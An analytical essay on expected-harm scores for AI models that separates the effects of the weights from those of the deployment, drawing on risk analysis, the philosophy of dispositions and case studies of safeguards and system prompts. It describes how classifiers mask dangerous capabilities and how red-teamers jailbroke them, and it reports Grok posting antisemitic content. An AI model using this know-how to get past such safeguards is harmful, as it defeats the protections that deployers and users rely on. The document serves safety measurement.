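# Expected-harm scores for AI models: separating the model's dispositions from its deployment exposure

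## What goes into an expected-harm score?

An expected-harm score estimates how much harm an AI model is likely to cause over a given amount of use. To calculate it, an analyst lists the harms the model might cause, multiplies the probability of each by a measure of its severity, and adds up the results. Developers could use the score to compare models, and regulators could use it to set a limit on the harm they will tolerate.

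The score depends on the model, but also on who uses it and for what, which tools and data the deployer gives it, what filters catch its mistakes, and how often people use it. Two deployments of the same *weights* (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) can therefore get very different scores. One has to look at the separate factors, because the total doesn't show how much comes from the weights and how much from the setting.

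### The formula

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives a simple example of the arithmetic. An operation has a 1% probability of an accident that would kill five people and a 2% probability of a different accident that would kill one. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 per run, averaged over many runs.

With an AI model it helps to split the probabilities further, because different people and things control different parts of them:

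H = N × Σₓ p(x) × Σₐ π(a|x) × q(a,x) × s(a,x)

Here x is a kind of situation the model may encounter, and a is an action it may take there. The sums run over all situations and, for each one, all actions available to the model.

| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| N | volume: the number of interactions | demand for the product |
| p | the mix: the share of interactions that are of kind x | users, and the deployer's choice of market |
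| π | the probability that the model takes action a in situation x | the weights |
| q | the chance that the action gets past the safeguards and causes harm | safeguards, permissions, the user's own means |
| s | the severity of that harm | who and what the action affects |

Suppose a company lets a model manage its servers. In 2% of sessions, someone asks the model to free up disk space on a machine that also holds live customer records (p = 0.02). The model deletes the records in one of every 500 such sessions (π = 0.002). The data can be restored from backups nine times out of ten, so q = 0.1, and a permanent loss costs $50,000. This one path to harm adds 0.02 × 0.002 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $0.20 to the expected harm of each session, or $200,000 over a million sessions.

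The company can change that figure without changing the model's weights. If it gives the model read-only access, deletion is no longer an available action and its term disappears. Better backups lower q. Moving the customer records to another machine changes the situation x, and may leave nothing valuable to delete. Permissions, meaning the tools, data and authority that a deployed model holds, enter the formula in three places. They are part of the situation, they limit which actions are possible, and they affect whether an action takes effect at once or waits for somebody's approval.

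Only π is a property of the model's weights, and only if x and a are defined carefully. The description of x must cover everything the model receives, including the user's request, the deployer's standing instructions and the list of tools. Otherwise π would shift whenever the deployer rewrote the instructions, and a change in the setting would look like a change in the model. The description of a must cover what the model actually produces. If an analyst recorded only "tries to write an exploit", a clumsy model and a skilled one might have the same π, and the difference in skill would wrongly appear in q. Recording the action as "writes an exploit that works" keeps skill inside π.

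A model's *disposition*, roughly how it tends to act across the situations it could be in, is a table of π values with one entry for each pair of situation and action. *Exposure* is everything the setting contributes: the users and their requests, the permissions, the safeguards and the volume. The inner sum, over actions, gives the *conditional harm rate*, which is the expected harm per interaction within one kind of situation. This rate mixes disposition and exposure because it contains q and s as well as π. Comparing two models' conditional harm rates therefore isolates the difference in their dispositions only if both models run behind the same safeguards and the same actions do the same damage.

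### Where the product comes from

People have calculated expectation values since the 17th century, but calling them "risk" is more recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of accidents at nuclear power plants, and describes expectation value as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines today.

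*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) is the usual starting point for risk analysis. Kaplan and Garrick argue that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. They also distinguish hazard from risk, writing risk as hazard divided by safeguards. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, a model's weights can be treated as a hazard, with the risk depending on how the model is deployed.

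Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. They held that one number was "not a big enough concept" for risk and wanted a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Their objection also applies to H. One model might have an expected harm of 100 because it will almost certainly cause a hundred minor harms, and another because it has a 1% chance of causing a single disaster of severity 10,000. Anyone who cares especially about disasters needs to see the individual terms, not just their sum. But a full risk curve for a deployed model would depend on the same p, π and q, so replacing H with a curve would not separate the model from its setting.

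Research on natural disasters divides risk more finely. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations disaster risk reduction office (UNISDR), treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, exposure is the people and buildings in the zone, and vulnerability is how easily those buildings collapse. Exposure has a narrower meaning here than for an AI model, since it covers only the people and things that could be harmed.

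*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) applies this scheme to AI and shows that systems can be risky for different reasons. Software that manages road traffic is a large hazard because a malfunction can kill. A recommender system on a very large platform may do little harm to any one person but still count as high-risk because it reaches so many people. A robot that helps care for the elderly is risky because its users are vulnerable. The paper points out that the EU's AI Act defines risk using only the probability and severity of harm. Such a definition combines the number of users, the strength of the safeguards and the model's behaviour into one probability.

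In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but added that "×" merely indicates interaction, so the equation is not meant for calculation. They used it to sort research by which factor it reduces. Alignment work reduces the hazards inherent in the model, monitoring reduces exposure to them, and robustness reduces vulnerability. This is close to a division between the model's weights and its setting, but the two don't fully match. Training a model to resist manipulative prompts counts as robustness in their scheme, yet it changes the weights, and in the formula above it would lower π in situations where someone attempts manipulation.

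### Attempts to put numbers in

SaferAI has come closest to producing an actual figure. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are only the source of risk. Their method estimates four quantities for each type of attack: how many actors attempt it, how many times a year each of them tries, how likely it is that all the necessary steps succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much a model with given benchmark results would raise them. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), combines the four quantities into expected annual economic damage. It distinguishes three ways AI can increase that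 damage: attackers succeed more often, launch more attacks, or target richer and better defended victims.

The method also partly meets Kaplan and Garrick's objection, because Murray and colleagues' simulations return a distribution over damages as well as an average. But none of the four factors depends only on the model. The number of actors and their rate of attempts correspond to volume and mix. The success probability depends on what the model supplies, how competent the attacker is and how well the victim has prepared. This makes the method suitable for estimating how much damage the world should expect, which is SaferAI's aim, but less useful for judging which of two models behaves better.

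It is also unclear whether anyone can know the inputs. Zanotti and colleagues argue that for general-purpose systems, the uncertainty is often too severe to assign probabilities. It is easy to foresee that someone will trick a coding model into writing malware, but much harder to estimate how often this will happen before the model is widely used. This uncertainty mainly affects p and q. Testers can at least estimate π before release for the situations they think of, by running the model in each one many times and counting the outcomes.

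In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or solely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. They recommend treating risk as severity times likelihood and weighting failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real use.

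### Expected harm as Chen and colleagues define it

*Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a metric that multiplies the severity of a harm by the probability that the user can bring it about, given the model's response. Chen and colleagues included this probability because a user who has received a harmful answer must still carry it out, whereas standard tests count every harmful request that a model fulfils as equally dangerous. They estimate the probability from *execution cost*, a grade from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult) that reflects the expertise, equipment and time an act requires and whether it is legal. A higher grade means a lower probability. Severity is also graded on a five-point scale. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned the grades, and human annotators checked those for execution cost.

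Chen and colleagues' main finding is that models are most likely to refuse the requests that people are least able to act on, a pattern they call "inverse risk calibration". They sorted the prompts in the Sorry-Bench benchmark by severity and cost, and recorded how often an open-weight OpenAI model fulfilled them. Among prompts of middling severity (grade 3), the model fulfilled 34.4% of those in the lowest cost group. The rate dropped to 6.9% in the next group, stayed near 1% in the three after that, and reached zero at the highest cost. These prompts all have the same severity grade, so if refusals followed expected harm, the model would refuse the lowest-cost ones most often.

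They also found that real users' harmful prompts had an average cost of 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat-4.8M, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. Prompts in four widely used safety benchmarks had an average cost about 1.47 times as high. In the formula's terms, the benchmarks draw on a different mix of situations than real users do, so a model can look well defended on a benchmark full of requests that few people make.

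To find the cause, Chen and colleagues looked for a refusal signal in the internal activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The signal was weak for the mildest prompts and strong for severe ones. Across the cost scale, it was high at both ends and lower in between. They conclude that severity drives refusal and that the model is largely insensitive to cost. The conclusion about severity seems right, but the one about cost fits the Sorry-Bench results less well. On Sorry-Bench, the lowest-cost requests got through most often, while in Llama they produced a stronger refusal signal than medium-cost requests did. The two results come from different models, which may fully explain the mismatch.

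The definition matters more than the finding for separating a model from its setting. The likelihood term takes the model's response as given, so it leaves out π, the chance that the model complies. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 and a model that never refuses would get the same expected harm for the same answer. The term does include a version of q, which depends on the attacker at least as much as on the model. A detailed answer may well save the user some effort, and the term reflects what the model wrote to that extent. But a trained chemist with a laboratory faces a lower cost than a novice does, whichever model they consult. Chen and colleagues graded the prompts and not the answers, so in their data a request has the same severity and the same cost for every model. The models differ only in how often they comply, which Chen and colleagues report separately.

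### Two models and two deployments

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the setting. Models A and B each receive two kinds of request, ordinary and risky. Every harm has severity 1, and both models have equal safeguards, so any difference between their conditional harm rates comes from π.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per 100,000 ordinary interactions | 1 | 3 |
| Harms per 100,000 risky interactions | 400 | 100 |

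Models A and B could each go into a consumer deployment, where 0.1% of requests are risky, or a specialist deployment, where 10% are. Model A does better on ordinary requests and model B does better on risky ones, so which model has the lower score depends on the share of requests that are risky.

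## What counts as the model's own disposition?

In that example, each model has the same two harm rates in both deployments, and only the mix of requests differs. The rates therefore seem to belong to the model and the mix to the setting. Philosophers have tried to draw the same line for ordinary objects, such as glasses, wires and keys, and several of the cases that gave them trouble have close counterparts in AI.

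### Masks and finks

On the simplest definition, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis. Under this definition, the object needs no intention. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly uses terms like "shutdown avoidance" to label kinds of language model output, without making claims about motives.

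The definition has a problem with cases where something blocks a disposition's effect. A fragile glass packed in padding would not break if someone struck it, yet it seems as fragile as ever. Philosophers say that the padding *masks* the disposition. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) repeats Alexander Bird's example that a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it but won't kill a person who takes the antidote. A classifier, a separate program that screens a model's answers and withholds harmful ones, can mask a model's disposition in the same way. If someone asks for a recipe for poison gas, the model writes it and the classifier blocks it. The user sees a refusal, but the model's weights are unchanged, and the recipe would get through if the deployer removed the classifier. In the formula, π is high and q is low.

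A *fink* changes the disposition itself just as it is about to show. In C. B. Martin's example, a device attached to a dead wire senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the wire live. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, electricity would flow" is therefore true even while the wire is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead just before contact. A household safety switch that cuts the power when current leaks works similarly.

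An AI service works like a reverse fink if it changes the model's weights when it recognises a dangerous topic. Suppose a model would readily explain how to grow a pathogen, but the service responds to any question about pathogens by attaching an *adapter*, a small add-on set of weights that makes the model refuse. A tester who asks about pathogens gets a refusal every time. These refusals are accurate evidence about the service but not about the original weights, which never handled the question on their own.

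Harm can also come from something that only looks like a disposition. David Lewis imagined a man who so hates the distinctive sound a foam dish makes when struck that he tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, if a faulty file tool erases a folder whenever a model asks to see the folder's contents, harm reliably follows the model's action, but the fault is in the tool.

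Philosophers disagree about whether and how to repair the definition. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), proposed looking for an *intrinsic* property, one the object has regardless of its surroundings, that would produce the result if the object kept it for long enough. This handles finks, since the live wire would conduct if it kept its free electrons. It doesn't handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple definition. On their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples.

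Testers don't have to wait for this debate to be settled. All sides can accept that testers should turn the classifier off to learn about the weights and leave it on to learn what users will receive.

Protection inside the weights is a harder case. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains. Is such a model disposed to give dangerous answers, with its refusals acting as a built-in mask? Choi says that an object with the structure of a fragile glass isn't fragile if it also has an internal property that would remove this structure if anyone struck it, though several philosophers disagree. Trained refusals, unlike a classifier, go wherever the weights go, which favours treating them as part of the model's disposition. But they can fail when a user writes a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past them. A table of π values can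 include both a low value for the plain request and a high one for the jailbreak.

### Is "harmful" like a key's power to open a door?

Lewis held that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. Exactly duplicating a glass is a thought experiment, but people routinely copy model weights, and anyone with the file can run a copy elsewhere and check whether it assigns the same probabilities to the same outputs.

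Not everyone accepts Lewis's principle. Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his front-door key would lose its power to open the door if someone changed the lock, even though the key stayed the same. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that many dispositions are *extrinsic* in this way. On her definition, an object can have an extrinsic disposition that a perfect duplicate lacks. Her examples include weight, visibility and vulnerability. A body weighs less on the Moon, and a city becomes more vulnerable when its walls come down. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* (Park, 2017) sets out her definition and disputes it.

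Harmfulness also looks extrinsic. One copy of a model might run on an isolated computer while an identical copy fills prescriptions at a hospital, and only the second could poison a patient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a narrow ability can become consequential when it operates through a powerful interface. If harmfulness is extrinsic, a set of weights has no degree of harmfulness on its own, so no adjustment to an expected-harm score could uncover one.

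The best reply comes from George Molnar, who argues that changing the lock takes nothing away from the key. The key is still disposed to open locks of a certain type, but the door no longer has a lock of that type. In the same way, both copies of the model are disposed to write the same prescription for the same patient record, but only the hospital acts on it. McKitrick thinks Molnar's reply fails, while Park sides with those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Park argues that a disposition concerns how an object would interact with another one, and that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed.

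To compare models, we need an intrinsic disposition that underlies their harmfulness, and the function π can describe one. McKitrick may be right that "harmful" names a genuine extrinsic disposition, but we don't need to settle that to make the comparison.

This does require describing actions more carefully. An earlier example recorded the action as "writes an exploit that works", but an exploit can stop working when the target's developer releases a patch. The model's π for the same request would then fall, even though what it writes hasn't changed. Molnar's solution of specifying the lock works here too, since the analyst can record the action as "writes an exploit that works against version 2.1 of the program".

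### Capability and disposition

Whether a model can do something is separate from how often it does it. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) says that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Here "tried" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the + sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will get this sum right, but it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its success is no evidence that it can add.

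To have an ability under Harding and Sharadin's full definition, a model has to succeed reliably under *some* set of background conditions, such as a particular style of prompt. It may fail under many others. They compare this with a vase expert who can't spot forgeries in bad light but still has the ability to spot them.

Tests of capability and tests of disposition therefore treat refusals in opposite ways. In Harding and Sharadin's protocol, the evaluator discards every output that wasn't an attempt and looks at how often the rest succeed. For disposition, the refusals are a large part of the result. If accidental successes are rare enough to ignore, the two are related by a simple product:

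π(working exploit | x) = P(tries | x) × P(succeeds | tries, x)

Suppose one model tries to write an exploit in 1% of cases and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while another tries in 90% of cases and succeeds in 1% of its attempts. Both produce a working exploit in 0.9% of cases, so scores from ordinary use would show no difference between them. A jailbreak that made them try every time would raise the first model's rate to 90% and the second's only to 1%. A hint that made the task easier could raise the second model's rate far more than the first's.

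*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls such a hint assistance, meaning a change in the input that reduces the work needed to reach a target without changing what is stored in the system. An attacker who pastes in a half-finished exploit has supplied part of the skill. The description of x should include that code, or the model will get credit for work the attacker did.

Capability can depend on the setting. Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities, which a model has only in a particular environment. A model that has memorised the answers to every question it will be asked in one deployment can answer questions there, even if it would fail on any new question. Similarly, the key in Shoemaker's example can open the door only while the old lock is in place.

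### Three things "the model's disposition" could mean

A single figure for a model's disposition could describe its average behaviour in its actual deployment, its whole pattern of responses across situations (the function π) in summary form, or its worst behaviour in any situation. The ranking of models A and B depends on which of these is used. The figures below are harms per 100,000 interactions.

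| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average when 0.1% of requests are risky | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Average when 10% of requests are risky | 40.9 | 12.7 |
| Average with both kinds of request weighted equally | 200.5 | 51.5 |
| Rate for the worse kind of request | 400 | 100 |

The average in actual deployment is a good forecast for that deployment as long as nothing changes. But it fails Lewis's duplicate test, because two identical copies of model A score 1.4 in one deployment and 40.9 in the other.

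An expected-harm score also hides how the harms are distributed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with pass rates. A model that solves the same six out of ten tasks on every attempt has a pass rate of 60%. A model that solves each of nine tasks on some attempts, but none on every attempt, can have the same pass rate. The distribution of harms affects what the deployer can do about them. If a model deletes records only when the disk is nearly full, the deployer can keep it away from full disks. If it deletes records in one session out of a thousand for no apparent reason, the deployer has no particular situation to avoid.

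The whole pattern preserves all of this and passes the duplicate test. Philosophers call a disposition with many different triggers *multi-track*. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. One number can summarise that pattern because Coulomb's law gives the force at every distance. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting a language model's behaviour on risky requests from its behaviour on ordinary ones. Reducing π to one number therefore usually means taking an average, and somebody has to choose the weights.

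Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions has the same difficulty. They propose that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of the possible cases. This works well for masks such as packing, since a packed glass that is fragile would still break in many of the cases where it was not packed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there are infinitely many cases, and it is very hard to define a proportion of them or to say how much each should count.

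Even if every kind of situation gets equal weight, the result still depends on how the analyst divides situations into kinds. With two kinds of request, the two models' equally weighted averages are 200.5 and 51.5. If the analyst splits ordinary requests into nine kinds, each with the same harm rate as before, the averages fall to 40.9 and 12.7, although neither model has changed. The ranking stays the same under any choice of weights only when one model has the lower rate in every kind of situation.

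A worst-case score uses the model's most harmful behavior in any situation, so the analyst does not have to weight the situations. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation at all. A worst-case score makes sense when an attacker can choose the situation, but it ignores how rare that situation is. It also depends heavily on which situations the analyst allows. For example, if a prompt contains a hateful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it, a model that obeys gets a very bad score for little more than copying.

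Whether a model could *ever* produce a given text is an even worse test of its disposition. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks each fragment of text at random. It has some chance of producing any passage, including harmful ones. A useful worst-case figure therefore needs a minimum probability and a list of admissible situations that partly reflects the model's permissions.

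### Where the model ends

These figures also depend on what counts as "the model". The narrowest definition includes only the weights. A wider one adds the *system prompt* (the deployer's standing instructions), and the widest also adds the classifiers and tools. A *configuration* is a set of weights together with the instructions, tools and safeguards it runs with.

Whether a classifier masks a disposition depends on whether we attribute the disposition to the weights or to the whole configuration. The classifier masks a disposition of the weights, but the configuration as a whole isn't disposed to give the user a harmful answer. Lewis noticed a similar choice with a disc that would look yellow to him. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together form a system with a disposition. He thought the choice didn't matter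 where the simple conditional analysis works. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) maintains that a system's disposition always implies the matching conditional, that the system would respond if given the stimulus, even if the conditional can't define the disposition. That is plausible for a whole configuration, but it fails for weights behind a classifier if "respond" means that the answer reaches the user.

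Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary at the core mathematical function, which takes a list of text fragments and scores each possible next fragment. They count everything else as background, including the procedure that uses the scores to pick a fragment. So even a test of "the weights alone" has to fix settings such as how much randomness the procedure allows, because π can change with them.

On one view, the boundary between a model and its deployment is largely a matter of convention, and whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model can count as part of it. But what stays fixed depends on who is evaluating. A developer can switch a classifier off, so under this rule the developer wouldn't count it as part of the model. Outside researchers who can reach the model only through the company's website can't switch it off, so they would. The developer and the researchers could then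 report different dispositions for the same weights while both following the rule, and a reader could make sense of the disagreement only if each report stated its boundary.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that one should assess risk for a "model-application-authority tuple" rather than for the model alone. The tuple has six components: the model, the process that assembles its prompt, the data it can read, its tools, the authority people have delegated to it, and human oversight. Risk then depends on exposure, how feasible an attack is, its impact, the maturity of the defences, and whether the organisation could reconstruct what happened afterwards. A public chatbot without tools typically gets medium priority, while a coding assistant with terminal access gets high priority. In their view, tool access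 and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size.

This is a sensible unit for a company deciding whether to let an assistant send email. But Natanzi and Tang don't specify how to combine the five risk factors, so their framework ranks deployments without producing an expected harm. It also doesn't separate the model's contribution from the rest. It can still help with comparing models, because it lists the other five components to hold constant when swapping the model.

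For models with open weights, which anyone can download, the only stable boundary is the narrowest one, which includes just the published weights, because these are the same for everyone who downloads them. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can attach the same system prompt and classifier to every conversation. Once it publishes the weights, each user decides which instructions, filters and tools to add, if any, and the developer's tests with its own classifier may not describe any of the resulting configurations.

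Users can alter their copies, however. Natanzi and Tang warn that even harmless *fine-tuning*, or further training for a specialised task, can weaken a model's refusals, and that an adapter can change the model's behaviour without changing the original weights. They add that there is still no reliable way to certify that safety training survives such changes, or even compression to run on cheaper hardware. An altered copy is a different set of weights with its own π. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should count the harm altered copies might do, but tests of the original can't establish how those copies will behave.

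## How far can the setting change the score of the same weights?

Safeguards, instructions, users and permissions can each change an expected-harm score while the weights stay the same. So can the volume of use, which multiplies the total. AI companies and researchers have documented these effects, but the evidence is uneven. Some testers repeated the same test with one thing changed, but in other cases several things changed at once or nobody published a count of the outcomes.

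### Safeguards: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released two configurations of the same weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software, while anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Fable has additional classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model.

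The cybersecurity screening works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The two results together determine whether to block the request. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their software directly to Fable get a refusal by default, but they can choose to have blocked requests rerouted too.

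At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in the rest. But the safeguards make a large difference on cyberattack tasks. In one test, a model has to turn a set of crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Mythos succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no separate figure for Fable, but said that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cyber tests, which made Fable's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests without rerouting them, Fable made no progress on the cyber tasks, although nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test.

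This is close to a controlled comparison, because the weights and the tasks are the same and only the safeguards differ. In the formula, blocking lowers q, the chance that an action gets past the safeguards and causes harm. Rerouting works differently, because another set of weights answers, with its own π. If the classifiers flag situation x with probability r(x), the configuration behaves like a weighted average of two models:

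π_Fable(a|x) = (1 − r(x)) × π_Mythos(a|x) + r(x) × π_Opus(a|x)

Anthropic likewise calls Fable's overall propensity "a mixture" of the two models' behaviour. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the same share of Firefox attempts triggered them, Fable would produce a working exploit about 9.4% of the time (0.993 × 8.8% + 0.007 × 88.4%). This figure is rough because the flag on ExploitBench came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model may have done part of the work before Opus took over.

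The safeguards cut one rate to about a tenth but changed very little outside the areas that the classifiers cover. Across harmful requests in 16 policy areas, Mythos gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time and Fable 96.94%, a gap well within the margin of error. The safeguards' effect on the whole score therefore depends on how much of the expected harm would have come from cyberattacks without them.

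The score also depends on how hard people try to get around the safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to talk a model through a short cyber task and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It got Fable to complete 5% of the tasks and Opus 4.8, which has weaker default safeguards, to complete 57%. The weights that Fable shares with Mythos write far more exploits than those of Opus 4.8, yet Fable as deployed gave this attacker far less help. The tasks in the two tests differ, but ranking the weights and ranking the configurations could easily put the two models in opposite orders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.

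Anthropic ran its main alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, on Mythos without the extra safeguards. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. This is hard to dispute for the weights, since identical copies have the same π, but it holds for the configuration only where the classifiers don't trigger. In a smaller test that tried to elicit misuse with the safeguards on, Fable fell back to Opus in more than half of the conversations. Fable was less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8, but the test didn't include Mythos without safeguards, so it can't show how much of that result was due to the safeguards.

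With the same configuration, the fallback rate was under 5% in ordinary use and over half in the misuse test, so how much of "Fable" output comes from Opus depends on who is using it.

Anthropic has also described the later pairs as the same model. Birchler's *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the September versions are "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the November pair "the same underlying model". In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo notes that the two 5.1 configurations scored 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the gap to Anthropic's cyber safeguards, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. More important for an expected-harm score, paddo reports attack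 tests in which every successful attack on Fable 5.1 hit the fallback model. Rerouting requests can therefore *raise* harm when the fallback model is easier to attack.

Comparing how much harm each product causes in real use wouldn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the products also have different users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) notes that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, while Fable 5.1 was open to everyone.

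### Instructions: Grok and the claude.ai system prompt

On 8 July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot and said, in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

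Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and singled out a few lines. They instructed Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

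On this account, the update changed p and left the function π the same, because the description of a situation x includes the standing instructions. Conversations now came with a different set of instructions, under which harmful replies were more likely.

Ablation is the right method for tracing this kind of cause, but xAI did not report how many harmful replies Grok gave with and without each line, and it had an obvious interest in clearing its model. The word "independent" is also too strong. The update may explain why the posts began when they did, but the same few lines might have made a different model merely rude. Musk himself said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds like a disposition. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. It also pointed to another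 change of instructions a few days earlier, when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The incident suggests that instructions can have a large effect, but it gives no way to measure that effect.

An Anthropic test comes much closer to a controlled comparison. A Claude model played the user in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic recorded the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations without a system prompt and in 96% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The failure rate fell from 42% to 4%, far more than the margins of error (14 and 6 points) could explain. The one weakness in this comparison is that the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the two sets of conversations aren't identical.

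Anthropic ran the same comparison on two older models, and repeated it for conversations that test child safety:

| Conversations handled appropriately | No system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm: Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Self-harm: Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Self-harm: Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Child safety: Fable 5 | 88% | 96% |
| Child safety: Opus 4.8 | 89% | 96% |
| Child safety: Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |

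On self-harm, Fable has the lowest score of the three without a system prompt and the highest with one. Some of the margins overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but Fable clearly gained more than Sonnet. That may be because Anthropic had just revised the prompt to correct faults that its reviewers found in the new model. On child safety, Sonnet's score fell on claude.ai while the other two rose. The effect of the claude.ai prompt therefore depends on the model's weights, so an analyst can't estimate it once and subtract it from every model's score.

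Anthropic's reviewers had noticed Mythos 5 suggesting substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker. The revised prompt made this less common, but it did less to reduce replies that treated self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic says it may have to address in training. With the revised prompt, Fable also refused 0.45% of harmless questions about the subject, up from none.

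### Users: the same advice for different people

The expected harm can differ between users even if the model writes the same words. Suppose someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular exercise. This advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old who runs, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

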